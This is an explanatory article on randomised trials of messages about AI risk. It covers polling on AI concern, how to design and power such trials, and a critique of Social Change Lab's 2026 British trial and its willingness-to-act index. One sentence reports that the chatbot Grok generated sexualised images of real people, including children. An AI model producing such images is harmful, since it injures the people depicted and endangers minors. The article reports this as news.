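# Randomised trials of AI risk messages: which framings move people to act

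## What is a message trial, and why run one on AI risk?

A message trial is an experiment that compares ways of telling people about a subject. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group a different text, picture or film, and then measure what participants believe, what they say they would do, or what they actually do. Political campaigns and charities have run such trials for decades. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have run them on the risks of artificial intelligence, which range from lost jobs to autonomous weapons and human extinction. Campaigners mainly want to know which of these warnings, if any, gets people to take political action, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or marching.

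### Concern without participation

Worry about AI is common, at least in the United States. In October 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

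Answers to survey questions shift with the wording, so a single poll is weak evidence. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that used random samples. In every one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the margin varied a good deal. Pew, which offers a middle answer, found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were in between. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse.

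Wording matters even more for the most extreme risks. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an Ipsos poll the next month, only 33% of Americans rated the risk of human extinction from AI as high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both figures can be true of the same public, because it takes very little for a respondent to be "somewhat concerned".

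Participation in protests, by contrast, has been small. A London march against AI in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, and one of the organising groups put the day's total at 500. Transformer's report from the march, *Scream if you want to move slower!*, called those numbers tiny beside other London protests, though a protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched in March and about 400 in July, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). A second London march, on 21 November, drew roughly 1,000 people according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), and "hundreds" according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

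So the marches are growing, but from a very low base. *How many people participated in the No Kings protests?* in the Hindustan Times reports that organisers counted about seven million people at some 2,600 "No Kings" events against President Trump in October 2025. That is around 2,700 people per event, well over twice the highest figure for the November march in London.

Marches are a crude measure, because people can write to a representative without joining one, and turnout depends on the organiser's mailing list as well as on public feeling. But Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sees the same shortfall in campaign group membership and in pressure on politicians. Its June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, argued that AI campaigners were short of most of the five things movements need: a shared grievance, a trigger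 event such as a disaster, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. The article also said that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys above.

If the lab is right about the five ingredients, better messages can help with only some of them. A well-chosen message might strengthen a grievance or supply a story, but it cannot provide a disaster or a budget.

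### The parts of a trial

Suppose a campaign group has written a petition asking Parliament to regulate AI, and wants to know what to tell people to get them to sign. It could talk about lost jobs, or about weapons that choose their own targets. Each of these is an *AI harm*, a kind of damage that AI may do. The *framing* is the choice of which harm to stress and how to present it. The *message* is the particular paragraph, picture or film that a person sees. Many messages can share one framing, and some may be much better written than others.

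The group recruits 3,000 adults, and a computer assigns each of them at random to one of three *arms*. The first arm reads the message about jobs and the second reads the message about weapons. The third is the *control group*, which reads a paragraph of the same length about gardening. Everyone then gets the same chance to sign the petition. Say that 100 of the 1,000 people in the control group sign it, 120 in the jobs arm and 150 in the weapons arm (the numbers are invented). The *treatment effect* of a message is the average outcome in its arm minus the average outcome in the control group:

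- jobs message: 12% − 10% = 2 percentage points
- weapons message: 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points

The weapons message therefore produced about 50 extra signatures per thousand readers. The other 100 people would have signed even if they had read about gardening instead. A campaigner who counted signatures without a control group would credit the message with all of the roughly 150 signatures, three times its actual effect.

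Signing a real petition is a *behavioural outcome*, an action that researchers observe. Asking people whether they would sign one gives a *stated intention* instead. Stated intentions are cheaper to collect, but usually far more people say they would act than actually do.

The example also separates two effects a message can have. *Persuasion* changes what someone believes or supports. *Mobilisation* gets someone to act, often someone who agreed already. If 60% of the control group favour regulating AI and 10% sign, a message that raises only support, to 66%, has persuaded people, while one that raises only signatures, to 15%, has mobilised them. When most of the public already leans the campaigners' way, as the American surveys suggest, a message that mobilises may be worth more to them.

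### Why a poll cannot answer the question

The Ipsos poll that found 33% rating extinction a high risk also asked about other harms. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Hacking ranks highest of these harms and extinction lowest, but messages about them may not rank in the same order.

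That could easily be wrong. People who already believe in a harm have little left to learn about it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to mean fewer American jobs, so telling them again may change nothing. A message about a harm that few people have considered might move them more, or less if they have ignored the harm because they find it far-fetched. People can also fear something without seeing it as a reason to sign a petition. Someone who worries about hacking may just change their passwords. A poll of people's existing worries can't show which of these possibilities is right.

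Adding questions about behaviour to the poll would not help much. Suppose pollsters found that people who fear extinction sign more AI petitions than people who fear for their jobs. The fear might have led them to sign, or they might be habitual activists who picked up the fear from other activists.

Reports from the two London marches illustrate the difficulty, because the reasons marchers give probably depend a good deal on who invited them. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, organised the November march, and the marchers whom Yeni Şafak quotes spoke of extinction and loss of control. At the February march, Transformer's reporter kept hearing about data centres and water, and noted that a group which coordinates protests against data centres had supported the event.

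Random assignment deals with this because the computer chooses each participant's arm without regard to age, politics, fears or history of activism. Before anyone reads anything, the arms are therefore alike on average in these respects. If more people then sign in the weapons arm, either the message or chance caused the difference, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The control group is used to estimate how people in the weapons arm would have acted without the message, which nobody can observe directly.

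Forced-choice tests like the Seismic Foundation's, where participants pick the messages they find most compelling, do not replace this step either. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) notes that what a person thinks about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. It also describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023. The vast majority of the questions in the database's public opinion surveys are about what people think, so most of the older evidence is of the kind least informative about action.

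### From public opinion to policy

Campaigners care about action because of a theory of how policy changes. In this theory, a message moves some people to write letters, sign petitions or march. Politicians then see that voters care about AI and may vote accordingly, and they respond with regulation. The theory depends on *salience*, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they judge politicians, not which side of it they take.

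David Green, an organiser of student protests in October 2026, gave roughly this account in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). He argued that polls show growing concern and that a focused grassroots effort must now bring it to politicians, who can then pressure AI companies. A shorter version of the theory leaves out the grassroots effort. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, published a poll in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* argued that policymakers who knew of this could become bolder.

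The shorter version has not done well. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of people still thought a slowdown would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be a bad one. The 55% is lower than the 2023 figure, but the questions differed, so support may not have fallen. But The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also noted that calls for federal action had so far produced little.

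Political scientists have found something similar outside AI. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with what citizens at different income levels had wanted. After they accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and organised interest groups, the preferences of the average citizen had almost no independent effect. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but mostly when the affluent wanted it too.

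Other researchers dispute how much weight this deserves. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies, and that when they disagree the rich win only slightly more often. In his 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Paul Burstein concluded that opinion does influence policy, more so when an issue is salient, which is the finding the campaigners' theory depends on.

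If Gilens and Page are closer to the truth, raising the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast from 64% to 70% would achieve little by itself, and campaigners have reason to prefer mobilisation to persuasion. But their results also give reason to doubt mobilisation, because groups with a mass membership had little independent influence in their analysis, while business groups had a lot. A message trial can't settle this argument, because it follows participants only as far as the petition and doesn't measure any effect on policy.

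### Message testing since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but campaigners knew little about how the warning affected members of the public who heard it.

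Nik Samoylov, founder of the small group Campaign for AI Safety, was among the first to test messages about AI risk. He wanted to write a handbook on communicating extinction risk and the case for a moratorium on more capable AI. He invited supporters to submit narratives for testing in surveys, surveyed people's reactions to billboards, and ran a test advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns, Australia, when the campaign had about $2,000 in its account. He noticed that a radio advertisement has to mention artificial intelligence several times because some people tune in halfway through. The radio test had no control group, so it could not show whether the advertisement led listeners to do anything. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reports that by October the group was putting up billboards in London before the British government's AI summit.

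Some people sympathetic to the cause feared that clumsy mass outreach would damage later efforts. That is a reason to test a message on a few hundred people before showing it to a city.

Students and academics then studied the question with randomised experiments. Some tested whether warnings of extinction change opinions at all, and whether they distract people from harms AI is already causing. These are largely questions about persuasion.

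Social Change Lab's 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants, focused on a "mobilization gap", in which majorities worry about AI and support regulation but few take part in advocacy. The lab asked for $52,750, including $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for experiments in the United States and Britain, with eight conditions in each. The experiments would compare messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. The lab planned to measure both intentions and what it called tangible actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. Transformer, which saw the lab's later research before publication, reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

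The first risk of failure the proposal listed was that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it. To guard against this, the lab planned to interview 20 to 30 movement leaders, funders and advocates, and to study earlier campaigns over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Interviews and history can suggest whether a result is plausible, but they can't measure how many of the people who read a message would later turn up to a march.

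## How is a trial designed so that its arms can be compared?

In the invented petition trial, 15% of people signed after reading about weapons and 12% after reading about jobs. If chance can't explain the gap, the campaign group's weapons message worked better than its jobs message. The group wanted to find out whether weapons are a better subject than jobs, and the result doesn't yet show that.

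To make the arms comparable, researchers have to choose the AI harms, write messages about them, decide what the control group reads, assign people at random, measure the same outcomes in every arm, and analyse the results according to a plan set in advance. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a difference between arms that has nothing to do with the harms.

### The trouble with one text per harm

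Suppose the jobs message is 90 words of employment statistics, and the weapons message is 150 words about a drone that hunts one man through a city. Besides describing a different harm, the weapons message is longer and more vivid, and readers may find it more or less believable. Any of these differences could have produced the three extra points. Recruiting more people would not show which one did, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between these two messages.

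Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argued that experiments using a single example of each category have a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. They describe contradictory studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses. Most of these studies had filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony, so they compared two particular people rather than two age groups. Wells and two other colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

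Wells and Windschitl suggest that the problem is easier to notice when researchers name the item they used instead of its category. "The drone paragraph beat the statistics paragraph" is plainly a weaker claim than "weapons beat jobs", though both describe the same result.

Fong and Grimmer, political scientists who study experiments with texts, make this point more formally. Random assignment identifies the effect of reading one text instead of another. To attribute that effect to a single feature of the text, such as its subject, researchers must also assume that no other influential feature varies with it, which is the kind of assumption that studies without random assignment require.

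Careful writing can remove some of the differences. The group can give every message the same length, opening and closing request, and ask a separate set of readers to rate how vivid each one is. Length deserves the most care. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, an experiment on British political arguments, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) measured seven background features of their texts, including readability and emotional tone. Only length had a clear effect, and longer arguments seemed more persuasive.

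Credibility is harder to control for. If people find extinction less believable than job loss however well the message is written, the difference comes partly from the harm itself. A trial that matched its texts on credibility would then remove some of the effect it was designed to measure.

### Several texts for each harm

The usual way to separate the effect of a harm from the effect of a particular text is to have several texts written about each harm, preferably by different people, with varying length, tone and detail. If five messages about weapons tend to outperform five about jobs, the difference is less likely to be due to one unusually persuasive text.

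Blumenau and Lauderdale wrote or adapted 336 arguments, using 14 styles of rhetoric to argue for and against 12 British policies. They showed pairs of arguments to 3,317 people and asked which was more persuasive. Appeals to expertise did well on average, and personal attacks and metaphors did badly. But arguments in the same style varied much more than the averages for each style did. Comparisons with other countries, for instance, produced some of the strongest and some of the weakest arguments in the experiment. Testing only one argument per style could therefore have produced almost any ranking of the styles.

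These were judgements of persuasiveness, which may not match changes of mind. In a separate experiment, though, the arguments judged stronger also did more to change other people's stated views.

Their analysis treats the texts as a sample from a larger set of possible texts. Applied to AI harms, and leaving out some details, the model would be:

effect of a text = average effect of its harm + that text's own deviation

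The model uses the spread among texts on the same harm to estimate how large the deviations usually are. If the weapons texts scatter widely, the average for weapons becomes less certain. With one text per harm there is no spread, so the analysis can't separate the two terms on the right.

Methodologists have recommended designs like this, with several messages in one study, for decades. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* found them more dependable and efficient than running many single-message studies and pooling them later. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that researchers still seldom took account of how they had sampled their materials, despite numerous warnings.

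Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks this tradition has the wrong aim. He argues that researchers should worry less about whether their texts represent all possible texts and more about whether the texts work for the reason the researchers suppose. In his view, five to ten well-chosen texts can be enough, and researchers should plot the result for each instead of reporting only the average.

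Simonsohn reanalysed a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret, which used 20 pairs of scenarios. On average, people found it more acceptable to reveal intentional misdeeds than unintentional ones, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant difference. The largest difference was for a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspected that people wanted to get the man help, not punish him.

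His objection has some force for AI messages, because nobody can draw a random sample from all possible paragraphs about job loss. A group's five texts come from one or two writers, and the model's average applies to texts like theirs. But a plot alone doesn't show how uncertain the ranking of the harms is. Since both methods use the same data, a campaign group may as well use both.

### Crossing harm with style

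The group may also want to know which style to use, a story about a person whom AI has harmed or figures. With a *factorial design*, it can test both questions in one trial by combining every harm with every style. Four harms and two styles make eight combinations, such as a story about job loss, figures about job loss, and a story about weapons.

If 200 people read each combination, 800 people read a story and 800 read figures, with both groups spread evenly over the harms. The comparison of styles uses all 1,600 people, and so does the comparison of harms, with 400 people for each harm. An effect of style can no longer be mistaken for an effect of the harm described, since every harm appears in both styles.

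Brodeur and co-authors used this design to test messages about AI and the environment. They tested all four combinations of positive or negative content with a scientist or a journalist as the messenger, and added a control group. The negative messages increased support for regulation, while the messenger made little difference. Testing content and messenger in two separate trials would have required more people to reach the same findings.

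A factorial design can also show whether the effect of a style depends on the topic, which statisticians call an *interaction*. For example, a personal story might strengthen a message about jobs but make a message about extinction sound like science fiction. Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting an average difference between styles. A thorough trial would also have several texts in each combination, because one story about job loss can't represent all such stories.

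### What the control group reads

The treatment effect depends on the control group as much as on the message. Suppose that 26% of the people who read a warning about weapons sign the petition. These invented figures show how three different control groups could lead to three different effects:

| The control group reads | Share who sign | Treatment effect | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
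| nothing | 22% | 4 points | the warning, the subject of AI, and reading any text |
| a text about gardening | 20% | 6 points | the warning and the subject of AI |
| a neutral text about AI | 23% | 3 points | the warning itself |

In this example, a dull text about gardening discourages two people in a hundred from signing anything. A neutral text about AI brings the subject to mind, and three more people in a hundred sign after reading it than after reading the gardening text. Neither effect is related to weapons.

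The best control depends on what the trial is meant to find out. A group deciding whether to send a leaflet should compare it with no text, because the alternative is sending nothing. A group that wants to know whether a warning has any effect beyond that of mentioning AI needs a neutral text about AI as the control. That text is hard to write, since even a plain description of how chatbots work may reassure some readers and alarm others.

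*Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) found that published experiments use unrelated texts inconsistently as placebos. It recommends averaging over many such texts when researchers don't know the side effects of any one text. Porter and Velez demonstrated this with 5,000 texts generated by the language model GPT-2, which they used in two experiments with 2,975 people. A few texts may be enough for most purposes. *Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a trial of 20 ways to raise Americans' trust in climate scientists, gives each member of the control group one of three texts, about neckties, baseball or dances.

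The choice of control doesn't affect how the messages rank. If 26% of people sign after the weapons message and 24% after the jobs message, the gap is two points whatever the control group read. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) review 1,149 studies, covering only comparisons between forms of message. They warn readers not to conclude from small differences that messages don't work, because two very effective messages may differ very little. MaxDiff surveys also compare messages only with each other, as in the survey of 1,063 people that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

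A trial can include an arm that checks whether the trial is able to detect an effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared articles that describe AI systems in human terms with articles that don't. It added a "Doomsday" arm, whose articles stressed severe risks to society, to check that a single reading session could shift opinions measurably. If the Doomsday articles shift opinions and the human terms don't, the human terms probably have little effect. If neither shifts opinions, the trial may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect.

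### Attention, dropout and measurement

Some people click through online surveys without reading, which makes every message look weaker than it is. Researchers catch them with attention checks, such as a question with an instruction to choose a particular answer. In the climate trial, people must pass two attention checks before the computer assigns them to an arm, so the checks can't remove different kinds of people from different arms.

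If researchers exclude people who fail a check given after the message, the arms may no longer contain comparable people. A long or upsetting text may lead more people to fail, and those who fail may be the ones it annoyed.

Dropout causes the same problem. Suppose a message about extinction has no effect, and 50 of the 200 people in its arm would sign the petition anyway, the same rate as in the control group. If 20 people who would not have signed find the message silly and close the survey, 50 of the remaining 180 sign. The signing rate is then 28% instead of 25%, so the message appears to work only because sceptics left.

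Equal dropout rates are reassuring, but the arms may still not be comparable, because one may lose sceptics while another loses people who are easily frightened. The safest course is to count everyone, including those who drop out, in the arm the computer assigned them to. This is easy when the outcome is signing a petition, because anyone who left without signing has not signed. If the outcome is an answer to a question about attitudes, the researchers have no answer from those who left and can only calculate how much the result would change under different guesses about what they would have said.

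Every arm must get the same request, in the same words and at the same point in the survey, whether the outcome is a stated intention or a real signature. When measuring attitudes, researchers can also ask the question both before and after the message. Adjusting for the earlier answer removes some of the noise caused by differences in people's initial views. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of participants the trial needs.

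*Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports robust evidence that the method is sound, even in very short surveys, despite the worry that people who have already given an opinion will stick to it. The method suits petitions less well, since people can't usefully sign the same one twice.

### How many people a trial needs

Even when two messages are equally good, chance will make more people sign in one arm than in the other. The standard error measures the typical size of such accidents. For two arms with n₁ and n₂ people, in which shares p₁ and p₂ sign, it is

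SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. When the messages are equally good, chance produces a gap that large 5% of the time. *Power* is the probability that a trial will find a significant gap when the true gap is a given size. Most researchers aim for 80% power, which requires a true gap of about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

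Suppose a trial has 1,600 people in eight arms of 200, and about 25% of people sign. The standard error of the difference between two arms is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 4.3 percentage points. The trial therefore has 80% power only for gaps of about 12 points or more, such as 25% against 37%. With 430 people per arm, the smallest gap it could detect with the same power is about 8 points. Detecting a 3-point gap takes roughly 3,300 people per arm, because halving the detectable gap requires four times as many people.

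Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund had about these dimensions, though its budget line could mean 1,600 people in each country or 1,600 across both. If the total was 1,600, each arm would have had 100 people and the smallest detectable gap would have been 17 points. The lab's later trial was bigger, with 3,467 participants and 11 arguments, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. If each person read one argument and there was a control group of the same size, each arm had about 290 people, enough to detect gaps of about 10 points at the same signing rate.

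A campaign group should probably plan for gaps of a few points rather than 10 or 12. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 message choices, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics, and the median of their average effects was a correlation of about 0.10. That is a gap of roughly 9 points at a 25% signing rate, but many of the studies measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. Hewitt (2024) also found small differences between 617 American campaign advertisements. That study used a complete archive of tests, which avoids the tendency of journals to publish the more striking results.

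Eight arms of 3,300 people each would require 26,400 participants. Even on the lower-cost interpretation of Social Change Lab's budget, recruiting them would cost more than $100,000, about twice what the lab requested for its whole project.

A trial can also detect smaller gaps without recruiting more people. Since every message is compared with the control group, researchers can make that group larger. With 438 people in the control group and 166 in each of seven message arms, the detectable gap between a message and the control falls from 12 points to 11, though comparisons between messages become a little less sensitive. Dropping weak messages before the trial helps more, as does a factorial design. With 1,600 people split across every combination of four harms and two styles, the trial can detect a 6-point gap between the styles and a 9-point gap between two harms. An interaction, such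 as a story helping the jobs message more than the weapons message, would still have to be about 17 points to be detected.

All these figures concern particular texts. To reach a conclusion about harms, the group has to allow for the luck of the writing too. Suppose that texts about the same harm typically differ from their average by 4 points in the signatures they attract. (The 4 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.) With m texts per harm and n readers per harm, the standard error for the gap between two harms becomes

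SE = √[ 2p(1 − p)/n + 2 × 0.04²/m ]

Adding readers shrinks only the first term. With 430 readers per harm and one text each, two harms would have to differ by about 18 points for the trial to have 80% power, compared with 8 points under the simpler formula. If the group divides the same readers among five texts per harm, the difference needed drops to 11 points, and with ten texts it drops to just under 10. Writing nine more paragraphs for each harm costs far less than recruiting thousands more people.

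### Many comparisons, and the message that comes top

Eight arms make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If all eight texts were equally effective and the researchers tested each pair at the 5% level, they would find 1.4 significant differences on average. These false positives tend to occur together, because an arm with an unusually high or low result by chance will differ from several others. The chance of at least one false positive is about a half.

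The simplest protection against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 28 pairs, the threshold for each test falls to 0.18%, and the smallest detectable gap with 200 people per arm rises from 12 points to 17. If the researchers compare the seven messages only with the control group, the threshold is 0.7% and the gap is about 15 points, so making fewer comparisons lets a trial detect smaller differences. Other corrections are less strict. Some of them limit the share of false alarms among the reported findings instead of the chance of any false alarm.

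The message at the top of the ranking usually looks better than it is, even after correction, because it ranks first partly on merit and partly because its arm happened to contain more willing signers. Suppose that seven messages all have a true signing rate of 25%, with 200 readers each. On average, the top one will show about 29% and the bottom one about 21%, so a campaigner who looks only at the ranking would see an eight-point gap between messages that are equally effective.

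Small trials also exaggerate real effects. If a message truly adds 3 points, a comparison between two arms of 200 has only about a 10% chance of producing a significant increase. When it does, the estimate must be at least 8.5 points, nearly three times the true effect, because anything smaller would not have been significant.

The model that treats texts as a sample gives some protection because it pulls extreme results towards the average. With the 4-point spread assumed above and 200 readers per text, if a text scored 10 points above the other texts about the same harm, the model would estimate its advantage at about 6 points.

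A better check is to test the leading messages again on new people, because chance differences in the new sample are independent of those in the first. In the climate trial, researchers will instead question the control group and the people in the five most successful arms again after about a week. This will show whether the effects last, but it protects less well against overestimating the winning message's effect, because an arm that happened to contain unusually persuadable people will still contain them a week later.

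### Fixing the analysis in advance

A trial with 28 pairs and five outcomes has 140 comparisons, of which about seven would be significant by luck alone. Researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data can nearly always find a significant result, often without intending to deceive. They may come to believe, for example, that writing to a representative was the outcome that mattered all along.

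*Preregistration* prevents this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data. A useful plan states the main outcome, the comparisons, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the method of correcting for multiple comparisons. The plan for the climate trial also includes parts of the computer code. Its primary outcome is trust in climate scientists. Its secondary outcomes are two behaviours: dividing real money between oneself and a scientific society, and signing up for a newsletter. Support for climate policies ranks third. The researchers will correct for multiple comparisons within each outcome but not across all of them, so they ask readers to treat effects on third-ranked outcomes with more caution.

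A preregistered trial can still be poorly designed. If researchers preregister a trial with one text per harm and 100 people per arm, the result will be uninformative even if they report it honestly.

A plan matters most for subgroups, because campaigners want to know which message suits which audience. In its proposal, Social Change Lab promised to identify at least three to five concerns and framings that raise people's intentions to act "across different demographic groups". If each arm has 200 people split equally among four age bands, only 50 people per band read each message, and the trial could detect only gaps of about 24 points or more within a band.

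Comparing a message's effect on two subgroups requires testing the difference between the effects. Suppose a message raises signing by 13 points among women and 8 points among men, with 100 women and 100 men in each arm. The effect is significant for women but not for men, so a report might wrongly conclude that the message works only on women. The two effects differ by 5 points with a standard error of almost 9, which is well within the range of chance. To have 80% power to detect a real difference of that size, the trial would need about 2,350 women and 2,350 men in each arm.

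## Which AI harms made people in Britain most willing to act?

Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial tested 11 arguments about the harms of AI on 3,467 British adults. AI's damage to the environment made people most willing to act, job loss ranked much lower, and human extinction ranked last. The lab also found that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was.

The lab summarised these results in July 2026 in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (2026), a Waging Nonviolence article that ZNetwork republished. The article gives no effect sizes. The more detailed numbers below, including an index of willingness to act and the share of people who signed a petition, come second-hand from commentary on the trial. They may well be accurate, but they don't include the raw averages for each arm, which are needed to judge how much the ranking means.

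### What the participants read

In a trial the lab had preregistered, participants read arguments about AI harms and then answered questions about what they were willing to do. The harms included environmental effects, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance, human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI, and harm to relationships, presumably such as people turning to chatbots in place of friends.

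In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned a "split-sample" design inside a representative poll, in which each person would see only one version of the material. With a control group, about 290 people would read each argument.

The second-hand description is also consistent with a design in which every participant read about several harms. This would make the comparisons more precise, because each person's answers about different harms could be compared. But reading one argument could affect how people respond to the next. Extinction may seem more far-fetched straight after a paragraph about water use, for example. And if people signed a petition at the end, the researchers couldn't tell which text had persuaded them.

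A bigger doubt comes from the lab's article, which calls environmental impacts the "strongest predictor of willingness to act". This could mean that the people who read about the environment were the most willing to act, but in statistics a predictor is often only correlated with the outcome. The lab may have asked people how much each harm worried them and found that those who worried most about the environment were also the most willing to act. If many of them were habitual activists, their worry would predict willingness to act even if the environmental text had no effect on anyone.

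Assuming the worse reading would be premature, because the lab says it ran a randomised controlled trial to find out which harms move people to act.

The claim is more naturally read as a comparison between trial arms. But the word "predictor" doesn't establish that the text about the environment changed people's willingness to act, which a campaigner choosing a leaflet needs to know.

There were eleven arguments for about as many harms, so each harm probably had only one text. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each text happened to be written.

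The news at the time could also have affected the answers. Early in 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter on opposition to AI, records investigations and calls for bans in several countries, including Britain. At the scandal's peak, participants in the trial reportedly expressed much more anger about child safety in their free-text answers that week. If the lab recruited for every arm at the same time, participants in all arms were equally exposed to the scandal, but it may still have made some arguments more effective than in a quieter month.

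### What a score of 14 means

On an index of willingness to act that runs from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. The lab must have rescaled the results so that the top harm scored 100, because a raw average of 100 would require every reader to give the highest possible answer to every question. The scores are not percentages of people.

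What counts as zero is less clear. Researchers often set the lowest result to 0, but extinction came last and scored 14. Perhaps zero stands for the control group. A harm's score would then be its treatment effect as a percentage of the largest treatment effect:

index = 100 × (average for the harm − average for the control group) / (average for the environment − average for the control group)

On this reading, the argument about extinction was 14% as effective as the one about the environment. Suppose the lab measured willingness on a scale of 0 to 100 points. The same four scores could then come from large effects or from tiny ones (the effects here are invented):

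| Harm | Index | Effect if the environment adds 12 points | Effect if the environment adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Job loss | 58 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Relationships | 38 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Extinction | 14 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

If each argument had 290 readers and people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference between two arguments would be about 2 points. If the environment argument adds 12 points, it beats the extinction argument by 10.3 points, or about five standard errors, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it adds 3 points, it wins by only 2.6, and two equally good arguments would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

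Rescaling can even make equally effective arguments look far apart. Suppose each of the 11 arguments truly adds 3 points. On average, chance alone would make the highest estimate about 5.3 points and the lowest about 0.7. On the index, these become 100 and 13, almost exactly the reported range. If each argument added 10 points, chance would typically produce a range of only 100 to 62, so a score of 14 would be good evidence of a real difference.

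The lab may instead have rescaled several outcomes separately, such as willingness to sign, join and protest, and then averaged them. The environment would then score 100 only if it led on every outcome. Or the lab could have rescaled the strength of correlations, which would fit the word "predictor". It probably didn't compare raw levels of willingness. If 40% of people were willing to act after reading about the environment, a score of 14 would mean that fewer than 6% were willing after reading about extinction, and one short text rarely makes that much difference.

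The American survey by Trippenbach and colleagues lends some support to extinction's low rank, since existential risk also came last there, though jobs did well. The order in the middle of the British index is less reliable. Although the environment adds 12 points, job loss and relationship harms differ by only 2.4, little more than one standard error.

### The petition

More than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is a behavioural outcome, but the figure combines all arms of the trial.

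The same overall signing rate can have opposite implications for a campaigner. If the overall rate were 26%, for example, people in every arm, including the control group, might have signed at that rate, which would mean the arguments made no difference. Or 34% might have signed after reading about the environment and 18% after reading about extinction, with the other arms in between.

The lab's article doesn't mention the petition, and the second-hand figure isn't broken down by arm, so there is no public evidence from this trial that one framing produced more signatures than another. The ranking that puts the environment first is based on stated intentions.

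The article reports no clear difference in signatures between the arms. This weakly suggests that they signed at similar rates, since a clear difference would have been the lab's most persuasive result. But the article is mostly a guide to fighting data centres and has only one paragraph on the findings. The trial was also too small to reliably detect gaps much smaller than 10 percentage points.

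The petition for AI regulation may have suited some arguments better than others. A person angry about water use might prefer a petition against a data centre, and a person frightened of extinction might want a halt to development. If so, a different petition could produce a different ranking of the same 11 texts.

### Why weapons could lead on threat and the environment on action

Transformer reports that autonomous weapons do most to make the public see AI as a threat, which seems at odds with the lab's ranking. The Contentious Politics of AI Network also describes research by the lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest.

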